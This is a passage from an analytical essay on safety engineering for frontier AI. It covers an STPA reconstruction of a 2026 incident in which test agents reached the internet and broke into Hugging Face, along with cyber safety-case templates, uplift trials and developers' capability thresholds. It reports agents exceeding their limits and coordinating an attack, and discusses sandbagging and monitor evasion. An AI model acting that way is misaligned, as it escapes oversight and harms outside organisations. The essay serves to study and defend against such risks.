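|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outside organisation's systems or data come to harm | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Hazard | Agents with reduced safeguards can act on systems outside their test environment | Agents reached the internet |
| Unsafe omission | Staff do not stop a test when agents exceed their limits | Staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June |
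| Unsafe timing | Staff restart tests before they know what the agents have done | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| Loss scenario | People who see a warning sign do not inform those who decide | Leaders of the July response did not know the significance of the message board |

Following Carlucci and colleagues, the hazard leads to three constraints:

1. Agents under test must not be able to reach any system outside their environment, even if they take over a service inside it.
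2. If agents communicate with each other or with the outside world without permission, a named person must stop every affected test within a set time. Nobody may restart the tests until someone has established what the agents reached.
3. If agents have entered an outside system, the company must tell its owner, cut off the agents' access and find out what they took.

OpenAI has since adopted measures much like the first two. It is adding independent layers of network isolation and clearer rules about who can stop a test or approve a restart. It also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For a new class of models that may have critical cyber capabilities, the requirement covers all tool use. Such monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day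 before the break-in, but it tuned them to this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so this result may overstate how well they work.

An analyst could have stated parts of this reconstruction in advance, without the benefit of hindsight. The analysis that Carlucci and colleagues published in June already included oversight that is slower than the AI and staff who shut an agent down too late. Finding the particular weaknesses that the agents exploited would have been harder, because some of them were previously unknown.

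Requirements that take effect only when a company releases a model would not have prevented the incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Companies also run these tests to decide which safeguards a released model needs, so the tests have to happen before release. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anyone who measured only the finished product could therefore have underestimated the danger of the tests by a factor of 100.

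Safety cases for frontier AI often have the same gap. Feakins and colleagues found that most focus on the decision to deploy and cover development only briefly, if at all. In the BIG structure, the test operation would need its own system argument, with Hugging Face among the parties at risk.

### Constraints without numbers

The reconstruction produces plenty of instructions for OpenAI's managers and almost nothing that a model could pass or fail. Even the instructions need numbers. One constraint from Carlucci and colleagues requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the AI system's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. A measurable version would be

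time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

In July, the agents took three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took 11 days to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough in July if the alert had come in time, but it could be too slow for a faster model.

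A requirement on the model is harder to derive. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a company runs 20,000 agents in each round of tests and will accept one break-out in 100 rounds (*T* = 0.01 and *d* = 20,000 per round). If the isolation fails to stop one attempt in 1,000 (*b* = 0.001), the highest acceptable probability that an agent attempts to break out is

p_max = 0.01 / (20,000 × 0.001) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

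or one agent in 2,000. But once an agent has found a way out and told the others, the isolation may stop hardly any of them. With *b* close to 1, p_max falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one agent in two million.

The agents also influence one another's behaviour, so *p* is not fixed either. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. A model that almost never attacks alone may nearly always join an attack by others. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would not discover this.

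STPA deliberately omits probabilities. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributes to Leveson the view that probability is unknowable, and Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best guide to severe events with no precedent. That is a good reason to use STPA to find hazards, but STPA gives a developer no way to decide whether a particular model is reliable enough.

### Systems that nobody controls

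Analysts can assign a constraint only to someone who can meet it, and a wider system often has no such person. The agents in the July incident used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. An analyst could require that no working credentials be public, but OpenAI does not control those users, and Hugging Face controls them only partly.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) list AI-specific causes for analysts to check and try out the list on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say their work does not yet fully address systems with many AI agents or systems without a single controller. The July incident involved many agents and several organisations, none of which controlled the others.

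The same difficulty arises with products for the public. The developer of a chat assistant can change the assistant's answers but can't make the parent read the packet. If the boundary also includes job applicants whom employers rank with the same model, the analysts may find that nobody can stop one applicant from being rejected everywhere.

People may not agree on what counts as a loss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree about what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane crashing. Nearly everyone would count liver damage as a loss, but there is much less agreement about an AI system that changes how people vote. An analysis that includes the public therefore needs a legitimate way to choose its losses before it can complete the first step.

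A narrower boundary makes the work easier, but *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that the more detailed the model inside the boundary is, the more readily people may take a completed analysis as proof of safety. A developer could analyse its test operation thoroughly without examining anything that happens to its users. Within such an analysis, the developer can sometimes replace a constraint that nobody can meet with one it can meet itself. For example, OpenAI cannot keep other people's credentials off the internet, but it can try to keep its agents off the internet during tests.

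## Starting from a threat model

A developer can keep its own agents off the internet, but it has no such control over a stranger who wants to use its model for an attack. It can describe the attack in advance and test whether the model would help. This description is called a threat model, and it includes an actor, a method and a target. For example, a data analyst with no security training might use a chat assistant to find and exploit a software weakness in a water company's computers.

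Feakins and colleagues compare threat models to what ISO/IEC call hazardous events. On this comparison, a threat model can replace the missing system hazard. An engineer reasons back from a car entering an occupied crossing to what the detector must do. In the same way, a developer can reason back from the attack on the water company to the help the analyst would need, and from there to a limit on the model's abilities. Nobody has to know which products will contain the model, because the attacker can use it directly.

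Threat modeling comes from computer security and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) how AI companies can adapt it. Analysts typically start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and list the steps an attacker would have to complete. They then look for bottlenecks, the steps that are hardest for attackers, because a model that helped with those would make the most difference.

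### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through the whole chain for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). They provide a template for an inability argument about the decision to release a hypothetical model. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if it had no safeguards.

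The template has eight levels, numbered 0 to 7. To get from one level to the next, Goemans and colleagues either split a claim into parts or replace it with a claim about something similar that is easier to test. Each move needs a supporting claim, for example that the parts cover the whole. They also list "defeaters", reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim.

Level 0 is the objective that the model's overall risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that involves weighing the model's benefits. They express the limit in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk.

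Level 1 divides the overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The template works through only the cyberattack domain. A full safety case would also have to show that no major domain is missing and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting this with outside assessments or a hazard analysis such as STPA.

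Level 2 separates conventional cyberattacks, which use techniques that people already understand and observe, from novel ones that only AI would make possible. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but it has to watch for novel ones after release because nobody has thought of them yet.

At level 3, conventional attacks become threat models. The actors fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. In the main example, the model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The non-expert might be an engineer or data analyst who knows little or nothing about security. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, or is an opportunistic criminal of similar skill. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend,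 so the model would only have to supply the skill.

This improvement is called uplift. In general, uplift is whatever a model adds to what a person or group could do without it, but Goemans and colleagues define it more narrowly, as raising an actor to a higher tier.

Nobody can responsibly test a model on a real power grid, so level 4 introduces proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity. Here they are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. Each set has threshold scores that correspond to tiers of attacker.

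Level 5 is the argument that these tasks and thresholds are adequate. The tasks should resemble the steps of a real attack, or at least predict success in one. To justify the thresholds, evaluators need baseline scores from non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search to help them. Experiments are the best way to get these scores, though experts can also estimate them.

At level 6, the developer chooses how to run the tests. The model can work alone as an agent or with hints from an evaluator, or human volunteers can try the tasks with its help in an uplift trial. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests as well as trials because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

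Level 7 contains the results, with independent reviews to catch errors and evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

### The requirement that comes out

For the main example, the requirement is roughly that the model must not score higher than the apprentice baseline on either set of challenges, whether it works alone or a technical non-expert uses it. A tester can check this without knowing anything about an integrator's product. The table compares how this requirement and the pedestrian detector's requirement are derived.

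| Step | Pedestrian detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A tolerable rate of hazardous events | "No unacceptable cyber risk", with no number |
| Event to prevent | The car enters an occupied crossing because the detector missed someone | A non-expert uses the model to attack critical infrastructure |
| Requirement in ordinary language | Identify pedestrians at 50 metres, in their correct position | Do not raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice |
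| Measurable requirement | Position within 5 pixels, accuracy of at least 0.93 | Score no higher than the apprentice baseline on two sets of challenges |
| Check on the translation | Expert review, or a simulated car whose detector makes every permitted error | Expert review, or experiments that measure how people score |
| Evidence | The detector succeeds in tests | The model fails in tests |

The last row makes a large practical difference. Pedestrian detectors and general-purpose models both score worse than they should when testers handle them badly. With a pedestrian detector, testers will probably reject a good detector as a result, but with a general-purpose model, they may approve a dangerous model.

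The template also has no equivalent of *d*, the rate of demands, or *b*, the share of failures that nothing else catches. The apprentice threshold comes from a ranking of attackers, not from a tolerable rate of attacks. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%. There will be ten more successful attacks a year. If only ten people a year attempt it, the same help will lead to one more successful attack every ten years. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, similarly criticize cyber testing in general. They want assessors to consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it, as well as what the model can do.

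### Whether the easiest attacks cover the harder ones

Seven tiers of actor, five methods and three kinds of target would give 105 threat models to test. Goemans and colleagues therefore advise developers to test at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that a model that can't do the easiest risky things is very likely unable to do harder ones.

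This seems reasonable for a model working alone. It is much less safe for a model that helps a person, because how much the model helps depends on what the person already knows. An expert can ask a precise question and notice when the answer is wrong, while a beginner may spend a week following a wrong answer. The same model could fail to bring a data analyst up to the level of an apprentice hacker and still save a professional hacking team a lot of time.

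The evidence on who benefits most is mixed. SecurityBrief UK reported on a benchmark by Hack The Box, a security training company, that tested teams of varying skill using AI agents. The higher-performing teams gained speed. In a randomised trial of individuals, described below, beginners seemed to gain more than technical people, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about biological weapons, argues that help for experts comes first and matters more.

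According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' policies mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for skilled, well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI in the short term and pay more attention to international norms.

The template widens the gap by counting uplift only when a model raises an attacker to a higher tier. A well-resourced state is already in the top tier, so by this definition no model can give it uplift. The definition also excludes a model that lets apprentices carry out ten times as many attacks at their existing level of skill. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a better framework would include the scale and frequency of attacks, as well as attacks by AI systems acting on their own.

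### Attacks missing from the list

A threat model can produce requirements only for threats that somebody has thought of. A developer can learn about conventional attacks from published research and outside experts, but governments keep some methods of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues list this secrecy as a defeater and suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which know more than they publish.

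Novel attacks are harder to deal with. Goemans and colleagues reasonably give no evidence that the division into conventional and novel attacks is complete, since it is complete by definition, but only because "novel" covers every attack that nobody has listed. The template then needs a claim, labelled C2.2, that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. It supports this claim with evidence that the developer monitors the use of its model and the wider threat landscape, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency.

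Feakins and colleagues object that C2.2 rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two, and I think the missing argument matters.

Even if all three are true, they show only that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond to it. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, someone would also have to argue that the response would come before the attack did serious harm. OpenAI's test operation did not meet that condition in July 2026.

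The template's own defeaters point to this gap. Harm could happen faster than the people monitoring can react, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. They can't withdraw it at all if they have published it for anyone to download.

A list can also include every step of an attack but omit what makes the attack dangerous. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and every observation fitted a category. But the catalogue had no entry for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as letting an AI system direct a whole attack and change its plan along the way. A developer that built its threat models from the catalogue would have tested the techniques separately and might never have tested them in combination.

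### How OpenAI selects its threats

Developers also leave some threats out on purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually explicit rules for this, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI tracks an area of capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
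2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that actor's skills by using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

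Three areas qualify, namely biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

The measurability criterion is the strangest from a safety engineer's point of view. If a car's engineers found a hazard they couldn't test for, they would probably redesign the car or restrict where it could go, rather than take the hazard off the list. OpenAI does keep a second list, "Research Categories", for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. These include nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, and its ability to undermine safeguards. For these, OpenAI promises further research on threat models and tests, and for some it also names possible responses.

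The severity criterion excludes most of the harms in the earlier examples. A model that left allergies out of hospital letters could kill many patients without the deaths reaching the thousands. The fifth criterion would also exclude a gradual loss of jobs if governments had a feasible remedy. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. For persuasion, which OpenAI handles outside the framework, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These measures may be sensible, but they do not come from a threat model with a threshold and a test.

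Requiring the harm to be new is easier to justify, since a developer can hardly prevent harm that people can already cause without its model. The fixed date also helps, because if every company compared its model with its rivals' latest models, each could conclude that it had added almost nothing, even if together they had added a great deal.

Other companies choose differently. One of Meta's cyber thresholds, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum, covers widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not mention fraud. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore derive different requirements without either making a technical mistake.

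### A proxy task against a real laboratory

Once a threat is on the list, the argument depends on how well the proxy task predicts real help. Researchers have recently tested this with human uplift trials, in which only some volunteers get a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, as an inability argument requires.

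The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without. They also tended to get further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

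Models of the same generation looked far more useful for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they also beat experts who had no AI.

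A developer that used on-screen questions as its proxy would therefore have expected much more help in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. For an inability argument, that is the safer error, because the developer would add safeguards it did not yet need. But this result does not show that on-screen tests always exaggerate the danger.

One reason is that the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished the core tasks that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means models might have made success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. An inability argument depends on the claim that there is no significant uplift, which is much stronger than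 the claim that the trial found no significant uplift. By combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an upper limit of about 2.6.

Another reason is that hands-on skill was only one of the obstacles. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models who requested the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%, rather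 than 21%. Much of the failure came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### Setting the baseline

The trial also shows that people can badly misjudge a baseline. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, nearly three times the actual figure. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models, both too high. In the cyber template, expert estimates can support the thresholds. If experts overestimated apprentices by a factor of three, a model could score far above a real apprentice and still pass.

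Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers in experiments may lack the motivation of real attackers and work under different constraints. Time limits can also differ between the groups being compared. Zhang and colleagues let novices work for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, while the experts behind the comparison scores had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A developer that set its threshold at the experts' scores would need to decide whether half an hour is enough for experts to show what they can do.

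Even an accurate measurement of uplift does not give the change in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered the possibility that a future repeat of the trial would find that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it illustrates how much the risk depends on everything else an attacker would need.

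### A cyber trial and its sequel

The closest thing to a direct test of the template's example is a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, were given a series of security challenges that formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty. Half had access to leading models.

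Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave them basic skills, or perhaps just the motivation to keep going.

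This trial would have been poor evidence for a developer to cite in an inability argument, partly because half of the participants with AI had requests refused. The models therefore had some of their safeguards on, and an inability argument has to hold without them.

The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running models available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The total cost was less than $20, and the agents' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge. Four months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming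 model.

Sperisen and colleagues used newer models and also had them work as agents instead of answering questions in a chat, so it isn't possible to say how much each change contributed. The comparison still supports Goemans and colleagues' advice to test agents as well as people. A safety case based only on volunteers with chatbots would have omitted the easiest route to the attack, which was having an agent carry it out.

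The agents' success does not prove that a novice could now bring down a power grid. The practice systems had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues say that useful tests will probably need them. Different proxies can also produce different results for the same model. In AISI's tests, one model that anyone can download performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks through simulated networks. A developer could choose whichever proxy made its model look safer. Goemans and colleagues list the incentive to do this as a defeater, and recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks. They also warn that adding up scores on separate tasks may miss what a model can do when it combines the skills.

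### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score is evidence that a model can't do a task only if the evaluators tried hard enough to get it to. Goemans and colleagues call a lack of effort or skill by evaluators "prosaic underelicitation". How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the threat model. A few sensible prompts may be enough if the attacker is a novice, but a state could give the model special tools, build an agent around it and train it further on examples of the task. For such an attacker, evaluators should try all of these and continue until further work brings little improvement.

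Both biology studies show that ordinary users can leave much of a model's ability unused. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models, so some people would have done better to copy the model's answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with model access never uploaded an image. These results are realistic for beginners in 2025, but they would be a poor guide to what a more practised user could get from the same models.

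Evaluators may also get less out of a model than an attacker would, through no fault of their own. Goemans and colleagues mention that people who find a better way to use a model may keep it to themselves, and that a state may have private data to train it on, such as a collection of unpublished software weaknesses. In both cases they propose a more cautious threshold, so that an unexpected improvement would not immediately make the model dangerous. They don't say how much more cautious it should be, and it is hard to see how anyone would decide without an estimate of how much the attacker could gain.

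A model could undermine its own evaluation by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of this. They recommended further training on correct solutions as a check, since a model would struggle to hide an ability under such training, but noted that the check can fail if the solutions are poor. OpenAI made sandbagging one of its Research Categories the following year. It proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability.

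The template includes the claims that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model, and that the choice of tasks and the thresholds are the only aspects of a proxy that need checking. Goemans and colleagues leave both as assumptions without evidence. Neither is true by definition, unlike the division into conventional and novel attacks.

They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that future versions attach probabilities. A rough calculation shows why this would help. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of four assumptions: the easiest attacks cover the harder ones, the list is complete, the proxy tasks represent real attacks, and the tests drew out the model's full ability. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If one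 assumption failed, the model could still be harmless, but the test results would no longer show it.

These doubts matter least when a model is far below the threshold. If the model can't solve even the simplest challenges, a somewhat unrealistic task or a clumsy prompt is unlikely to be hiding apprentice-level skills. AISI says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, and that developers of more capable models will need to show that their safeguards prevent misuse.

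## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

An inability argument fails once a model can do the harmful thing. Developers would rather decide beforehand what to do about that, so their frontier safety frameworks contain rules with the same conditional form:

If a model reaches capability C, the developer must have safeguards S in place before taking step D.

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer needs certain safeguards in place before taking a further step, such as releasing the model, using it inside the company or training it further. OpenAI, for example, sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development too.

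A capability threshold works differently from an ML safety requirement. A requirement on a pedestrian detector limits its errors, perhaps to one missed pedestrian in 50,000, and if the detector does worse, the engineers must improve it or leave it out of the car. When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer takes on extra duties. The model hasn't failed, and the developer was probably trying to make it that capable. Somebody still has to work out how well the safeguards must perform.

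Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed for severe harm.

### From a threat model to a threshold

Google DeepMind explains most clearly where its thresholds come from. Its analysts identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then set the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. If every path to a harm requires capability C, a model without C can't contribute much to that harm. A model with C won't necessarily lead to the harm, because an attacker still needs materials, time and a motive. A threshold set this way should therefore be cautious, unless the analysts have overlooked a path that requires less capability from the model, such as one where a more skilled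 person uses a weaker model.

The developer then has to turn the threshold into something it can test. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats. OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind that nobody writes down. It therefore tests whether a model can troubleshoot experiments, and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" based on how well experts do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains these results for Astra, a model it released in September 2026:

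| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may know the answer. This moves Astra's score on the multiple-choice test from below the threshold to above it. Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI treated Astra as High.

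The threat model is about novices, but the tests compare the model with experts on written questions. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with access to models completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

Since models improve between tests, developers also want some warning before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" for this purpose. Anthropic used to require a fixed sixfold buffer, but dropped it in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size.

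### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI assessed Astra under version 2 of its framework, which dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting that version in August.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
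|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | One threshold for known weapons and one for novel weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm, with a lower level for significant harm |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: exploits unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without people | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
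| AI research | Could replace all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Substantially accelerates progress, or could automate the work of any Google team improving AI |
| Other dangers | Sabotage by a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting | None | Large-scale manipulation, and a model that could undermine human control |
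| Baseline for help with weapons | The best models of 2023, for novel weapons only | The tools of 2021 | No generative AI |

The same model could trigger different duties at different companies. If AI tripled a company's pace of progress, the company would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research but not OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI has designated a model Critical in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's policy has no threshold.

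Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model that reaches a "critical" capability level, as part of its assessment of the remaining risk. For the lower "tracked" levels, which it added in April 2026, the company assesses the remaining risk without requiring a safety case. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the tracked levels an improvement, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

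The safeguards a developer requires can also depend on its rivals. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind likewise considers what other public models can do. This makes some sense, because an attacker who can use an unprotected model has little need of a protected one. But it also means that the same capability can require weaker safeguards when competitors protect their models poorly.

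### Anthropic's thresholds, clause by clause

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have the parts of a threat model:

| Part | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Help | The model can "significantly help" | The model can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
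| Task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design and deploy a new chemical or biological agent, from end to end |
| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The threshold for known weapons is vague where a tester most needs precision. When Hong and colleagues combined all their laboratory tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The policy gives testers no way to decide whether that would be "significant" help. Because the threshold uses the word "deploy", a model that helped people produce a pathogen but not spread it would also stay below the threshold on a literal reading.

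*CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic responded with measures that included classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and controls on who may be exempt from the classifiers.

Anthropic revised its wording for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The change log contains no further explanation, but an older threshold suggests a reason. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced states. A model might do that in many ways, including administrative ones such as speeding up a programme's paperwork.

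The current wording addresses the danger that a model could replace the few people who know how to design such a weapon. This lets evaluators ask a better question: whether a capable team with the model could do the specialist's part of the work. But the threshold now depends on expertise being the main barrier. A model that halved the time needed by a team that already had a specialist might not reach the threshold, although it would make an attack more likely.

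In August 2026, Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models could replace this expertise, according to Webull. It rated the risk as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

The AI research threshold covers models that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

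One threshold is reached when Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). This is demanding because a model that could do the work of nine in ten of them would not qualify, even though it would transform the company.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling comes largely from automated research, rather than from more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

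In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so a model's "effective scale" grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling would mean two years of that progress in one, or growth of 9² = 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive is not enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026, to clarify that it refers to progress, not productivity, and again in July. The July revision addresses AI tools that only offset a slowdown. Suppose effective scale used to grow ninefold a year, would now grow only threefold without AI tools, and still grows ninefold with them. The tools have doubled the pace, since 3² = 9, but the model hasn't reached the threshold because growth is no faster than before.

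The revision makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, because there may be no reason to expect acceleration if AI only offsets a slowdown. The revision also means a company could owe half its progress to AI without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From safety levels to a strong argument

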